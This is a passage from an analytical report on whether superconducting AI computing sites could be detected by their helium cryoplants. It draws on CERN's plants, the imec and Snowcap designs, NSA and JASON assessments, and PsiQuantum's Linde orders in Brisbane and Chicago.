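The cold box would be the best evidence of cooling to 4.5 K, but in a finished plant it is usually indoors. CERN is adding two plants for the High-Luminosity LHC, an upgrade that should start operating in 2030. Monneret's *HL-LHC Helium cryogenic plants enters installation phase* describes a layout with the compressors in one building, the main cold box in another, and a second cold box underground.

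A plant is easier to detect during construction. The tanks for CERN's new plants took more than eight days to travel from Portugal, under escort as an abnormal load. The compressors followed in September 2025, according to CERN's *Long Shutdown 3 incoming*. Later that year, two cold boxes arrived from Germany, each 16 meters long and 3.5 meters in diameter. *A cryogenic winter for tomorrow's accelerator* reports that they traveled by barge on the Danube, Main and Rhine and then by road. Tests were due by the end of 2026, more than two years after the first tanks arrived. A smaller plant would attract less attention. The cold box for the particle detector is only 5.9 meters long and 2 meters in diameter, so an ordinary truck could carry it.

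Noise is a weaker clue than the size of the machines suggests, because sound fades with distance and an operator can muffle it. The Superconducting Magnet Division's *Noise Level Matrix* (2003), from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, lists 94 to 101 decibels inside a building with helium compressors and 77 to 92 decibels outside with the doors closed. CERN installed two large silencers because its cryogenic equipment could disturb nearby neighborhoods, and most of its sites are now close to or below 45 decibels at the perimeter at night, about as loud as a quiet office. Some of the remaining sound comes from cooling towers and transformers, which data centers also have.

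CERN submits a noise assessment to local authorities, along with its construction permits, for every significant new project. A similar assessment for another site, if published, could reveal the compressors before they started running, so noise rules may help an observer more than the noise itself.

### Why there is no cold spot

A plant's insulation hides its cold parts from thermal cameras, because so little heat leaks through that the outer walls stay almost as warm as the air. The gas tanks are not cold.

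NASA has tested this on a much larger vessel, a sphere at Kennedy Space Center that is 21.6 meters in diameter and stores hydrogen at about 20 K. The vacuum between its inner and outer walls contains perlite, a light mineral powder. *Return to service of a liquid hydrogen storage sphere*, by Krenn and Desenberg, reports that a 2009 thermal image showed a clear cold patch where some of the perlite was missing. After NASA replaced the missing perlite and put hydrogen back in, a 2018 image showed no cold region.

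The amount of hydrogen that boiled away explains the difference. After the repair, the sphere lost about 0.81 m³ of liquid a day. Boiling that much hydrogen takes about 300 watts, or 0.2 watts per square meter of the outer wall. This would cool the wall by only a few hundredths of a degree, much less than the effect of sun or wind. Helium is colder than hydrogen, but the owner of a helium vessel that let in much more heat than this would have a strong reason to fix it, because refrigeration is expensive. Equipment that turns liquid nitrogen into gas outdoors can become visibly cold, but hospitals and factories use such equipment too.

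The compressors produce nearly all of a cryoplant's heat, and their oil carries most of it to water-cooled heat exchangers. CERN's cooling water typically reaches the equipment at about 22 °C and returns to the cooling towers at 30 °C (Claudet 2025, *Heat recovery at CERN*). With that 8 °C difference, removing the 4.5 MW of heat from Point 1.8's main refrigerator takes almost 500 m³ of water an hour.

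Estimating power from these towers would be as difficult as it was at Google's site in Omaha, because CERN's cooling towers can remove 450 MW, but its equipment never produces more than about 200 MW of heat. An operator can also send heat elsewhere, as CERN does at Point 8, where two 5 MW heat exchangers now supply a network that heats buildings in the nearby French town of Ferney-Voltaire. This could make the cooling towers less conspicuous, but the connection required a public agreement and about two kilometers of pipe.

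### Helium inventory and losses

The LHC and its detectors contain about 130 tonnes of helium, and CERN keeps some more in reserve. Before the accelerator started, Laurent Tavian, the head of CERN's cryogenics group, said the inventory was less than 1 percent of annual world production (Johnston, *Let the cooling begin at the LHC*, 2007). He expected to lose about 25 percent of it every year through leaks, whereas some of CERN's earlier accelerators had lost their whole inventory in a year.

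The forecast was about right at first. *The LHC Cryogenic Operation Availability Results from the First Physics Run* (Delikaris, Brodzinski and colleagues) reports helium losses of 30 percent in 2010 and 25 percent in 2011. Newly commissioned storage tanks contributed to these losses. A search for leaks helped reduce them to 16 percent in 2012, and *LHC cryogenics* (Brodzinski, Claudet and colleagues, 2017) gives 13 percent for 2015. Delprat, Bradu and colleagues report that consumption was down to 900 kilograms a month in 2022, which is about 11 tonnes a year, or 8 percent of the inventory.

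The 2022 figure equals 3 to 4 kilograms a day per plant. If a computing site with one plant lost helium at the same rate, a standard 4.5-tonne container would replace its losses for more than three years. At the 2010 rate, the site would need slightly more than one container a year. Even at that rate, helium deliveries would be too infrequent for an observer to notice by watching the gate for a few weeks.

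Deliveries are also an unreliable measure of losses. CERN needs seven containers in a normal year, almost three times what it lost in 2022. Some of the rest can go to experiments and test facilities. Between early March and mid-October 2016, CERN received 21.4 tonnes for the LHC, lost 15.3 tonnes and passed 6.5 tonnes on to these users (Delprat, 2016). CERN has also stored helium with outside companies over the winter and brought it back in spring.

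### What would be different at a computing site

The LHC needs some cryogenic equipment that a superconducting computer would not. Its main magnets operate at 1.9 K because they can produce a stronger field at that temperature and because helium becomes a superfluid, which conducts heat extremely well. To reach 1.9 K, each plant has an additional unit with cold compressors, which lower the pressure above the liquid helium so that it boils at 1.8 K. Superconducting chips that run at 4 to 4.5 K would not need this unit. They also would not need transfer lines up to 3.3 kilometers long, since the computer could be next to the cold box.

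The magnets and their supports weigh about 36,000 tonnes, and helium refrigerators alone would take too long to cool them from room temperature. For the first cooldown, CERN therefore uses liquid nitrogen to bring them to about 80 K. In 2007 Tavian expected this to take 10,000 tonnes of nitrogen, with one truck arriving every hour for two weeks. Perin (2025) gives a more recent estimate of 11,500 tonnes, or about 500 containers. That is roughly 0.3 tonnes of nitrogen per tonne of equipment. At that ratio, a computer with 100 tonnes of cold parts would need only one or two containers. Once the magnets are cold, the refrigerators are designed to run without nitrogen, partly to avoid constant truck traffic.

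CERN would differ most from a superconducting computer in the amount of helium it holds. In Delprat's 2016 breakdown of a 150-tonne stock, 120 tonnes are in the magnet sectors and only 10 tonnes are in the plants and their storage, with the rest in reserve. The magnets sit in a bath of liquid helium that absorbs sudden heat. A computer might need some liquid helium for the same reason, but the amount would be tiny compared with what a 27-kilometer ring needs.

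CERN needs so much storage mainly to hold the magnets' helium when it empties them. It is doing that now, after the LHC shut down on June 29, 2026, and the helium will stay in storage until the accelerator restarts in mid-2030, according to CERN's *Ongoing upgrades on the road to HiLumi* (2026). Point 1.8 also has to supply a magnet-testing facility. Its tanks are therefore a poor guide to how many a computing site would have.

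CERN's other plants suggest a smaller number. The two plants for the High-Luminosity LHC will each provide 14 kW of cooling at 4.5 K, and each has two new 250 m³ tanks. The plant for the particle detector provides only 800 W at that temperature but also has two 250 m³ tanks. An observer who saw two such tanks at an unfamiliar site might reasonably suspect a cryoplant but could not tell its size from the tanks.

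A commercial computing site might need more spare equipment than CERN. Claudet, Gayet and Wagner specified no backup for the main machines of the LHC's refrigerators, because the accelerator could run at reduced performance if a compressor or turbine failed. In 2022 the cryogenic system was available 99.5 percent of the time, not counting interruptions caused by the magnets or by failures of water and power. That is good for an accelerator, but many data center operators would want better and might install a second plant. Compressors also need major overhauls, and CERN sent its compressors back to the manufacturers for this work after about 40,000 hours of operation. If a commercial site did the same, its suppliers could learn something about how heavily it was using its plant.

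An observer who recognized a cryoplant could roughly estimate its cooling capacity by dividing its electricity use by 250. A twofold error in the power figure would cause a twofold error in the cooling estimate. The estimate would also be too high if the site used some of its electricity for warmer equipment or had an inefficient refrigerator.

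## The imec and Snowcap designs: how much cooling an AI system would need

An AI site might need ten cryoplants like CERN's or a fraction of one, depending on how much heat its chips would give off at 4 K for a given amount of computing. Nobody has built a superconducting system large enough to measure that, so the figures have to come from designs. The most useful ones come from imec and Snowcap, and they are not independent. Two of Snowcap's founders, Anna Herr and Quentin Herr, previously worked on superconducting chips at imec, and both co-authored the paper by Kundu and colleagues.

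### A blade of 64 processors

Kundu and colleagues modeled a "blade," a single assembly with 64 processing units in an eight-by-eight grid. Each unit is a stack of chips that does the job of one GPU. One chip does the arithmetic, another distributes the work, and the rest hold fast memory. Vertical superconducting wires connect the chips. Conventional processors are hard to stack this way because they give off too much heat. The whole grid operates at 4 K.

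The arithmetic chip measures 144 square millimeters and runs at 30 GHz. Its peak speed is 2.45 petaFLOP/s (2.45 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) on 16-bit numbers, compared with 0.99 petaFLOP/s for an H100. The paper's description of the circuits behind this figure appears to be wrong. It gives the chip more than 400,000 multiply-and-add circuits with about 8,000 junctions each, which would require 3.2 billion junctions, but at the paper's own density the chip has room for fewer than 600 million. But about 51,000 circuits would be enough to reach 2.45 petaFLOP/s, and that many would fit.

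A superconducting memory cell in this process takes up almost 90 times the area of a conventional one, so the blade has only fast, temporary memory at 4 K. Its main memory is 2 terabytes of DRAM, the kind found in most computers, kept at 77 K. The DRAM packages work at that temperature without internal changes.

A link connects the memory and the processors, which run at different temperatures. Its copper lines cross a glass bridge from the memory side and continue as superconducting wires on the processor side. The link has 20,000 lines to the processors and 10,000 back, which together give the blade 30 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, or 0.47 terabytes per second for each unit.

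According to the model, the blade would train three large language models 3.5 to 4.4 times faster than 64 H100s. Its peak speed is only about 2.5 times higher, and the rest of the speedup comes from moving data faster. For inference (running a trained model), the blade would be 9 to 11 times faster, because inference spends more of its time waiting for data from memory.

These results assume that each unit has 16 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 34 times what the link in the baseline design provides. With the baseline link, a unit would have a seventh of an H100's memory bandwidth. When Kundu and colleagues raised the bandwidth from 0.5 to 32 terabytes per second for one inference task, the time fell from 8.8 seconds to 0.52 seconds.

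More bandwidth also means more heat at 4 K, because every extra copper line conducts heat from the memory side. The design could need more lines than the paper implies. The paper lists each line at 1 "Gbps," which normally means gigabits per second, but the total of 30 terabytes per second requires each line to carry a gigabyte per second, eight times as much. Faster lines could be used instead of more lines, but they would probably use more power. Kundu and colleagues say the bandwidth can change with the power budget, but they leave the breakdown of power use to later work.

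The speeds are projections. The team made and measured individual wires, junctions and capacitors, and checked its performance model against real GPUs but not against a superconducting computer.

### The kilowatt in the shoebox

imec's 2024 overview does give a wattage, for a stack of 100 boards that would fit in a shoebox. The stack would perform 20 exaFLOP/s (20,000 petaFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers. It would use 1 kilowatt at the cold temperature, which imec equates to 500 kilowatts at room temperature. Each board would do 200 petaFLOP/s on about 10 watts. The blade of Kundu and colleagues would reach 157 petaFLOP/s, so the two publications seem to describe roughly the same machine.

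At peak speed, the shoebox would match about 20,200 H100s. Colossus 2, the most efficient site in the earlier comparison of AI data centers, has 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, so it would need about 17 MW to do the same work. That makes the shoebox about 34 times as efficient, with cooling included. imec also advertises more than 100 trillion operations per second per watt, but it seems to count more generously there, using 8-bit numbers and including operations skipped because an input is zero. With 16-bit numbers, 20 exaFLOP/s from 500 kilowatts is 40 trillion operations per second per watt.

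Is one kilowatt realistic? The published device figures allow a rough check. A multiply-and-add counts as two operations, so 20 exaFLOP/s means 10¹⁹ of them per second. Each one uses a circuit of about 8,000 junctions, and imec puts the heat from one switching event at 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. If every junction switched once each time, the arithmetic alone would give off:

10¹⁹ per second × 8,000 × 2 × 10⁻²⁰ J = 1.6 kW

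In practice, only some of the junctions would switch. If about 60 percent did, arithmetic would account for the entire kilowatt, leaving nothing for memory, communication or heat leaking in through wires. imec's figure is therefore physically plausible but leaves little margin. It is also sensitive to the switching energy, which Mustafa and Köse put at about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, five times the value assumed here. With five times the heat and the same refrigerator, the shoebox would be only about 7 times as efficient as Colossus 2.

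The two power figures imply a refrigerator that uses 500 watts for every watt of heat it removes, twice as much as CERN's plants but a tenth as much as small cryocoolers. With cryocoolers, the shoebox-sized system would lose most of its advantage.

imec says that the cooling pays for itself somewhere between tens and hundreds of petaFLOP/s, and that commercial cryocoolers the size of three server racks can provide it. Three racks of equipment could hardly cool the shoebox, since even CERN's 800-watt plant takes up much more space. The claim makes more sense for a much smaller machine. At the shoebox's efficiency, 100 petaFLOP/s would produce only 5 watts at 4 K. That is about the power of 100 H100s, so a superconducting computer might save electricity long before it was big enough to need a cryoplant.

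### Snowcap's factor of 25

Snowcap has published less than imec. When it announced a funding round in June 2025, it claimed about 25 times the performance per watt of today's best chips, cooling included. That is a startup's forecast for a product it has not shown publicly. The figure is close to the factor of 34 from imec's design, but the agreement adds little confidence because of the shared founders and technology.

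The comparison with "today's best chips" will also become less favorable over time. If GPU efficiency kept improving by a factor of 1.34 a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found, GPUs would be about 4.3 times as efficient by mid-2030 as when Snowcap made its claim, and a 25-fold advantage would shrink to about sixfold. Snowcap could improve its design in the meantime, but it has not announced a date for its full systems.

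Nvidia's Rubin Ultra server, due in 2027, is expected to draw about 600 kilowatts, according to Reuters. A superconducting replacement that was 25 times as efficient would use 24 kilowatts. Even if all of that power went into a refrigerator as efficient as CERN's, the refrigerator could remove only 96 watts of heat at 4.5 K, which is more than a typical cryocooler can handle but very little for a cryoplant.

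Snowcap's chief executive, Michael Lafferty, told Reuters that the company's superconducting material, niobium titanium nitride, depends on Brazil and Canada for key ingredients. The chips need only thin films of it, so an outsider would probably learn more from the refrigeration than from the supply of these ingredients.

Great Sky is working on light-based superconducting chips. Its December 2026 announcement, published by Photonics Online, gives no speed or power figures, so it is not enough to estimate the size of the refrigerator the chips would need.

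### From a GPU site to a cryoplant

Snowcap's claim can serve as the starting point for a whole site. Suppose an owner replaces a data center with 100 MW of GPUs by a superconducting one that does the same work. At a gain of 25, the new site uses 4 MW. If all of this power drove refrigerators at 250 W/W, they could remove:

4 MW / 250 = 16 kW at 4.5 K

One LHC plant provides 18 kW of cooling, so the site would need slightly less than one plant's capacity. The superconducting equivalent of a 1 GW site would be a 40 MW site with 160 kW of cooling. That is close to CERN's entire system, which has 144 kW of cooling and 40 MW of installed power.

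The general formula is:

Maximum cooling at 4.5 K = power of the GPU site / (gain × specific power)

The gain here is the improvement in performance per watt, counting the power used for cooling. The table applies the formula to three gains, all at a specific power of 250 W/W. The lowest is close to what imec's design would achieve with the higher switching energy, or what Snowcap's would achieve after GPUs have improved for several more years. The highest would need better chips than either imec or Snowcap has described, better refrigerators, or both.

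| GPU site | Gain | Superconducting site | Maximum cooling at 4.5 K | Equivalent in LHC plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 5 | 20 MW | 80 kW | 4.4 |
| 100 MW | 25 | 4 MW | 16 kW | 0.9 |
| 100 MW | 100 | 1 MW | 4 kW | 0.2 |
| 1 GW | 5 | 200 MW | 800 kW | 44 |
| 1 GW | 25 | 40 MW | 160 kW | 8.9 |
| 1 GW | 100 | 10 MW | 40 kW | 2.2 |

A higher efficiency gain shrinks both the power supply and the cryoplant, so an owner does not exchange one large signature for another. If the chips were only modestly better than GPUs, the replacement for a 100 MW site would still draw 20 MW, enough for the satellite methods that work on ordinary data centers, and it could also have several cryoplants the size of those at the LHC. If the chips were 100 times better, the site would draw about as much power as a hospital-sized building with ordinary chillers, and its cryoplant would be much smaller than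 the one at CERN's Point 1.8.

The visible equipment would shrink somewhat more slowly than the cooling load. CERN has the same two helium tanks at an 800-watt plant as at a 14-kilowatt one, so a 4-kilowatt plant might have similar tanks. Its compressors would be smaller but would still need a building or a soundproof enclosure. At a site at the efficient end of the table, the tanks could therefore be more conspicuous than the substation.

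If the owner kept the full 100 MW instead, a superconducting site with a gain of 25 would do as much computing as 2.5 GW of GPUs. It could need up to 400 kW of cooling at 4.5 K, which is the output of 22 LHC plants and almost three times that of CERN's whole system. Such a site would look like both a large data center and a very large cryogenic installation.

### Why these are upper limits

The calculation assumes that all the power goes to refrigerators at 4.5 K, but a real site would also need power to cool the DRAM at 77 K. If a refrigerator reached the same fraction of the Carnot limit at both temperatures, removing a watt of heat at 77 K would take only about 11 watts of power, but the memory could give off much more heat than the logic. Ordinary computers for storage and external communication would also use power, as would pumps, lighting and power supplies.

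No published design specifies how large these shares would be. Suppose that the 4 MW site used 1 MW for room-temperature equipment and 1 MW for cooling at 77 K. The remaining 2 MW could remove 8 kW of heat at 4.5 K, less than half the capacity of an LHC plant. A closed 77 K refrigerator could remove about 90 kW without deliveries of liquid nitrogen. If the owner instead bought liquid nitrogen and let it boil away, the site would need almost 40 tonnes a day, since each kilogram absorbs about 200 kilojoules as it boils.

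The system might also need more memory. A hundred of the blades that Kundu and colleagues modeled would have 200 terabytes of DRAM. Matching their peak speed would take almost 16,000 H100s, which together have about 1,270 terabytes. Some AI work could run with less, especially if data moved as quickly as the model assumes. But an operator who wanted to match the GPUs' capacity would need more than six times as much memory at 77 K as the published design contains.

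Snowcap's claim concerns chips, so the saving for a whole site could be smaller. If 10 MW of the original 100 MW went to equipment that superconducting chips did not replace, the new site would use:

10 MW + 90 MW / 25 = 13.6 MW

Its overall gain would be only about 7, and its maximum cooling load would fall from 16 to 14.4 kilowatts. This site would be easier to detect by its power use than the simple example suggests, but not by its cryoplant.

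imec's figures give a lower cooling load for the same task. Work that takes 100 MW at Colossus 2's efficiency would need about six shoeboxes, with 6 kilowatts of heat at 4 K. At imec's 500 W/W they would use 3 MW. At CERN's 250 W/W they would use half that, but the heat at 4 K would be the same. This shows a weakness in working backward from a claimed gain: the result depends on which refrigerator the company had in mind. If Snowcap assumed less efficient cooling than CERN's, its chips must give off less heat than the table implies.

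The upper limit would not hold if the chips performed worse than promised. The same amount of computing would then produce more heat, and the owner would have to install more refrigeration or accept less computing. An observer therefore could not assume that a site with an oversized cryoplant contains a correspondingly powerful computer.

### What the NSA expected in 2005

US intelligence agencies were interested in superconducting computers long before the current demand for AI. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, asked a panel of experts whether the technology could replace silicon in its largest machines. NSA's *Superconducting Technology Assessment* (2005) concluded that superconducting technology was an excellent candidate for a computer of about 1 petaFLOP/s. The panel thought that design and construction of such a machine could start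 by 2010 if the government spent $372 million to $437 million on development over five years.

The assessment drew on an earlier design study called Hybrid Technology Multi-Threaded (HTMT). The cold part of the HTMT computer would have occupied about 1 cubic meter, contained 512 modules with several chips each, and given off 1 kilowatt of heat at 4 K. Electronics around this core would have passed data to and from it, and an optical network would have connected those electronics to conventional memory and storage at room temperature. The finished machine would have looked like a room of ordinary racks around a cold vessel, with a refrigeration plant nearby.

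imec's shoebox has the same cold load but promises 20,000 times the speed. The comparison is not quite fair, since AI can use 16-bit numbers and scientific computing generally needs longer ones. The older circuits also wasted most of their power. They received a constant current through resistors, which gave off heat even when no junction was switching. By the NSA panel's estimate, this loss was about 20 times the switching power at 100 GHz. More recent circuit designs avoid the resistors. Even so, much of the improvement exists only on paper.

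The panel expected the wiring to add more heat at 4 K than the chips. The chips might contribute as little as several hundred watts, but the cables to room temperature could add kilowatts. Superconducting circuits run on millivolts, so a large machine needs thousands of amperes, and the thick metal that carries such a current also conducts heat. Moving data to and from warm memory takes thousands more lines. Optical fibers would let in about a thousandth as much heat as metal wires, but the panel considered them proven only for data going in. The pulses from superconducting chips are too weak to drive an optical output easily.

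Kundu and colleagues move the memory to 77 K, which shortens the busiest connection to a few centimeters and reduces the temperature difference across it. The computer would still need a link to the outside world. If the older estimate is indicative, a site could need much more cooling than the chips alone would require, which is another reason to treat imec's one-kilowatt figure with caution.

NSA's assessment says refrigeration is "not considered to be a problem," because existing machines for accelerators and superconducting magnets could provide it. The panel noted a choice between a few large cooling units, which were more efficient and more mature, and many small ones, which would let operators repair one part of the computer while the rest kept running. The panel recommended developing a cooler of 10 watts or more at 4 K for modular machines. Sixteen years later, Holmes and Van Sciver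 still found few coolers of about that size on the market.

Memory and manufacturing were the bigger concerns. According to the assessment, researchers had long considered memory the "Achilles heel" of superconducting logic, and it proposed developing three kinds in parallel. The largest digital chips at the time had just over 60,000 junctions, about a ten-thousandth of the number that would fit on the arithmetic chip in the blade. The most advanced US production line, at Northrop Grumman, had shut down the year before. No factory had all the skills needed to package large numbers of superconducting chips.

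### What JASON expected in 2012

Seven years later, another government advisory panel was much less enthusiastic. JASON, a group of independent scientists, studied the question for the NSA after a workshop in June 2011. Its report, *Superconducting Computing* (Eardley, Garwin and colleagues, 2012), advised against building a general-purpose superconducting processor at petaFLOP/s scale. The panel thought the technology was unlikely to beat conventional chips in speed or energy use within ten years. Japan's K computer, which used silicon chips, had already passed the old target by reaching 10.5 petaFLOP/s.

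The study compared the energy needed for individual operations, assuming 300 W/W for cooling. An attojoule (aJ) is 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and a femtojoule (fJ) is 1,000 aJ. "28 nm" and "7 nm" are generations of conventional chip manufacturing, and the 7 nm generation was still a forecast.

| Operation | 28 nm chip | 7 nm chip (forecast) | Superconducting chip, with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One logic gate | 200 aJ | 35 aJ | 120 aJ |
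| Moving one bit by 1 mm | 100 fJ | 70 fJ | Less than 1 fJ |
| Reading 32 bits from a small memory | 5,000 fJ | 875 fJ | 50 fJ |

Superconducting chips had a large advantage in moving data but only a small one in logic, which the next few generations of silicon would reverse. In the model by Kundu and colleagues, most of the blade's advantage also comes from data movement, and AI systems move a lot of data. JASON's pessimism about general-purpose processors therefore does not rule out a large gain for AI. JASON's figure for reading memory is weaker evidence because it was an estimate for a magnetic memory that researchers were still developing.

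Eardley and colleagues also calculated a minimum switching energy of about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Below that, random thermal motion at 4 K would flip junctions too often for a million of them to run for 30 years without an error. imec's figure is a third of this minimum. A designer can go lower by tolerating or correcting some errors, and the study suggests that certain searches could do so. But if imec had to triple its switching energy, the heat from the arithmetic circuits would also triple. For the 100 MW example, the cooling load could rise from 6 kilowatts to about 17, roughly the output of one LHC plant.

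More efficient refrigerators would reduce a site's electricity use and heat output without changing the amount of cooling the chips need. Eardley and colleagues listed commercial machines at 220 to 1,000 W/W and called for the development of one at about 100 W/W. The Carnot limit allows such a machine, but it would have to be more than twice as efficient as CERN's.

Like the NSA's panel, JASON saw the lack of dense memory as one of the biggest obstacles. A petabyte of superconducting memory would need about 10,000 square meters of chips, compared with about 100 square meters for ordinary DRAM. Because superconducting chips give off so little heat, engineers could stack them into roughly 10 cubic meters. JASON cited the LHC as proof that refrigerators could cool something this large, and concluded that a computer could in principle keep all its processors and memory in liquid helium. Such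 a computer would have no separate 77 K memory, and more of its electricity could go to the helium plant.

Signal delay also limited how far apart the parts of the HTMT design could be. Signals take more than 30 billionths of a second to travel 10 meters, and a 30 GHz processor goes through about 1,000 cycles in that time. Eardley and colleagues therefore stressed that the racks of warm memory had to closely surround the cold core. An owner could put the compressors and gas tanks farther away, as CERN does, but would have a strong reason to keep the computer itself in one compact building.

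Neither study predicted trouble in cooling such a machine, though the NSA panel doubted that the United States could supply the refrigerators. No American company had made a large helium plant in the previous ten years, and the country had lost the capacity to do so in 1993, when Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator in Texas. The panel named two European manufacturers of large refrigerators, Linde and Air Liquide, which had divided CERN's order, and considered their few Japanese competitors less proven.

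## PsiQuantum's plants in Brisbane and Chicago: cryoplants bought for computing

Linde, one of the two European manufacturers that the NSA panel named, is now building helium cryoplants for PsiQuantum, a California company that wants to build large quantum computers near Brisbane, Australia, and in Chicago. The computers are unfinished and are not AI systems, but the two projects are the closest precedents for a superconducting AI site because PsiQuantum ordered an industrial cryoplant for each before construction of the computing facility began.

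### Why a computer that uses light needs cooling to 4 K

PsiQuantum uses photons as qubits, while many other quantum computers use superconducting circuits or single atoms. The photons travel through channels on silicon chips. Heat disturbs them much less than it disturbs most other qubits, but the machine also has to detect them one at a time, and its detectors are superconducting. Each detector is a very thin wire carrying a current just below the level at which it would stop superconducting. When a photon hits the wire, a small spot briefly stops superconducting, and the resistance there produces a voltage pulse.

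These wires need about the same temperature as the Josephson junctions in superconducting digital logic. PsiQuantum gave the operating temperature as 4 K when it announced its contract with Linde.

The amount of cooling is also similar to what a large AI site might need. Decker, Zinzius and Stiasny (2025), in *A cryogenic cooling plant for the world's first utility-scale quantum computer*, give the capacity of the Brisbane plant as 36 kW at 4.5 K. All three work for Linde. The plant will have twice the output of an LHC plant and will cool cabinets holding tens of thousands of chips, linked by optical fiber. At CERN's 250 W/W it would use 9 MW of electricity. If Snowcap's claimed 25-fold gain were real, a superconducting AI site with the same plant could do as much work as a large GPU site:

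36 kW × 250 × 25 = 225 MW of GPUs

Like superconducting digital logic, a photonic quantum computer operating at 4 K needs no helium-3. An analyst who found a large cryoplant but no helium-3 orders therefore could not rule out quantum computing.

### Brisbane: the order came before the final site

PsiQuantum ordered the Brisbane plant from Linde in late 2024, but the order became public only when the two companies announced the contract some months later. In May 2025, Nundah News' *Quantum Cooling Facility to Power Computer Project Near Brisbane Airport* described a cryogenic facility of about 3,437 square meters, comparable to a supermarket, with equipment that Linde would build in Europe and ship to Australia. The companies did not disclose the price, according to Refindustry's *Linde Engineering to Supply Cryogenic Plant for PsiQuantum in Australia*.

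PsiQuantum's *Australian Industry Participation Plan Summary* (2025), a draft government filing from July 2025, puts the project's total capital cost at A$1 billion to A$2 billion and lists its type as "Other productive facility." Anyone sorting such filings by type would have learned almost nothing, but the description further down the form identifies the project as a quantum computer.

Early in 2026 the airport site was still vacant and the planning consultation had stalled, according to Nundah News' *$940M Quantum Computer Project at Brisbane Airport Faces Delays* (2026). In May PsiQuantum switched to a site at Petrie, 28 kilometers away. Capital Brief's *PsiQuantum dumps Brisbane airport plan in favour of new site* attributes the change to engineering and technical difficulties at the airport. The new site is a former paper mill, and PsiQuantum (2026) cited its existing power and utility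 infrastructure as an advantage. That infrastructure might also appeal to a buyer who wanted to avoid attention, because a new substation is one of the signs analysts look for.

When PsiQuantum broke ground at Petrie on June 18, 2026, Linde was still manufacturing the cryoplant, with delivery due in the second half of 2027. The cryoplant will take almost three years from order to delivery, and PsiQuantum must then commission it before installing the cabinets. For roughly the first 18 months of that period, satellite images of the original site at the airport would have shown an empty plot, and an analyst relying on that address would have been watching the wrong place.

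### Chicago: what a public purchase reveals

The Chicago machine will stand in the Illinois Quantum and Microelectronics Park (IQMP), a 128-acre campus on the site of a former steel mill. A company owned by the University of Illinois runs the park, and the state pays for much of it. The cryoplant appeared in public records before anyone had chosen a supplier. When PsiQuantum announced the project in July 2024, the state budget already included $500 million for the park, including $200 million for a cryogenic plant.

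IQMP asked for bids in August 2024 and chose Linde. The University of Illinois Board of Trustees' *Purchase Recommendations for Illinois Quantum and Microelectronics Park, LLC* (2024) covers two helium refrigeration systems, Cryoplant A and Cryoplant IL, for an expected $77 million. The trustees approved another $22 million for related equipment, engineering, gases and spare parts. The document even contains Linde's proposed payment schedule:

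| Date | Payment | Share of the contract |
|---|---|---|
| November 6, 2024 | $2.3 million | 3% |
| December 27, 2024 | $28.5 million | 37% |
| April 27, 2025 | $23.1 million | 30% |
| April 28, 2026 | $11.55 million | 15% |
| October 28, 2026 | $11.55 million | 15% |

On this schedule, IQMP would pay 70 percent of the price within six months of signing the letter of intent, long before there was a building to put the equipment in. Someone with access to a buyer's bank records could thus notice a cryoplant purchase very early.

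The document does not give the cooling capacity, and the price gives only a rough minimum. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, awarded Air Liquide a contract of about £15.1 million (roughly $20 million) for a plant with 2 kW of cooling at 4 K. At the same price per watt, $77 million would buy slightly less than 8 kW. Large plants usually cost less per watt, so the two Chicago plants together probably provide more than that.

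The trustees also approved a $15 million order toward a new substation that could supply 350 MW. Even a plant as large as Brisbane's would use less than a twentieth of that. The substation will serve a campus with several tenants, but an analyst who saw only its size might reasonably suspect a big GPU data center.

Some people have described the park as a data center even though its owners have publicized its purpose for two years. Planetizen's *Illinois considers spending $1 billion in taxpayer money on data center* (2026) reported in November that a "quantum computing campus and data center" was under construction. In IQMP's *Setting the Record Straight*, the park's chief executive, Harley Johnson, denied that the park is a data center or will contain one.

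### Delays and changes of plan

Cook County contributed $20 million toward buying and installing Cryoplant A. The county said IQMP ordered the plant in November 2024 on an 18-month delivery schedule, which would put delivery around May 2026. In October 2025 the University of Illinois System's *Announcement of a Sole Source Purchase* (2025) announced a further contract, worth about $6 million, for Linde's US subsidiary to install and commission a cryoplant. The park's published minutes up to April 2026 do not mention a delivery, so the plant may have arrived late or gone into storage.

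The buildings have taken longer than planned. In April 2025, the developers aimed to deliver the first phase in June 2026, although changes to PsiQuantum's power needs had already affected the schedule, according to IQMP's *Board of Managers Meeting Minutes* (2025). By November, completion was expected in 2027, according to The Quantum Insider's *Phase One Construction Begins on Chicago Quantum Computing Facility* (2025). In April 2026, IQMP's chief operating officer told the board that the park's facilities would be complete in fiscal year 2029, which ends in June 2029.

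Cryoplant IL probably has the longest wait. Cook County's announcement places Cryoplant A at PsiQuantum's facility. Huang (2026) reports in *How much public and private money is powering Chicago's quantum push?* that a separate university building, the National Quantum Facility, will also house shared cryogenic equipment. Johnson described that building as still in conceptual design in mid-2026, almost two years after IQMP chose Linde.

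The machine itself could change too. At IQMP's board meeting in December 2025, a PsiQuantum executive said the company was investigating "alternative cooling materials" for the Chicago computer and that a switch would not affect the timeline. The minutes do not identify the materials. A supplier's records show what a customer wanted when it placed the order, which may later change.

The table compares the projects as they stood in late 2026.

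| | Brisbane | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | PsiQuantum | IQMP, with public money |
| Equipment from Linde | One plant | Two plants |
| Cooling at 4.5 K | 36 kW | Not in the purchase approval |
| Price | Undisclosed | $77 million for both plants |
| Order | Late 2024 | November 2024 |
| Planned delivery | Second half of 2027 | About May 2026 for Cryoplant A |
| Site | Under construction since June 2026 | Under construction since late 2025 |

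### How few companies build plants of this size

Linde and Air Liquide still dominate the market, as they did when CERN split its order between them. Linde won the contracts for both of PsiQuantum's sites. Air Liquide won the British contract and supplied ITER, the international fusion experiment in southern France, with three refrigerators that together provide 75 kW at 4.5 K. They entered service in 2025, according to chemXplore's *Air Liquide*.

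Procunier's *Cold Power* links the small number of vendors to long lead times and fragile supply chains. His firm produced designs for the Chicago park and his article promotes the project, but the delivery times support him on this point. Plants with tens of kilowatts of cooling at 4.5 K are rare. Linde's figure of more than 500 installed cryogenic plants can mislead because it covers every kind of customer, including makers of medical scanners.

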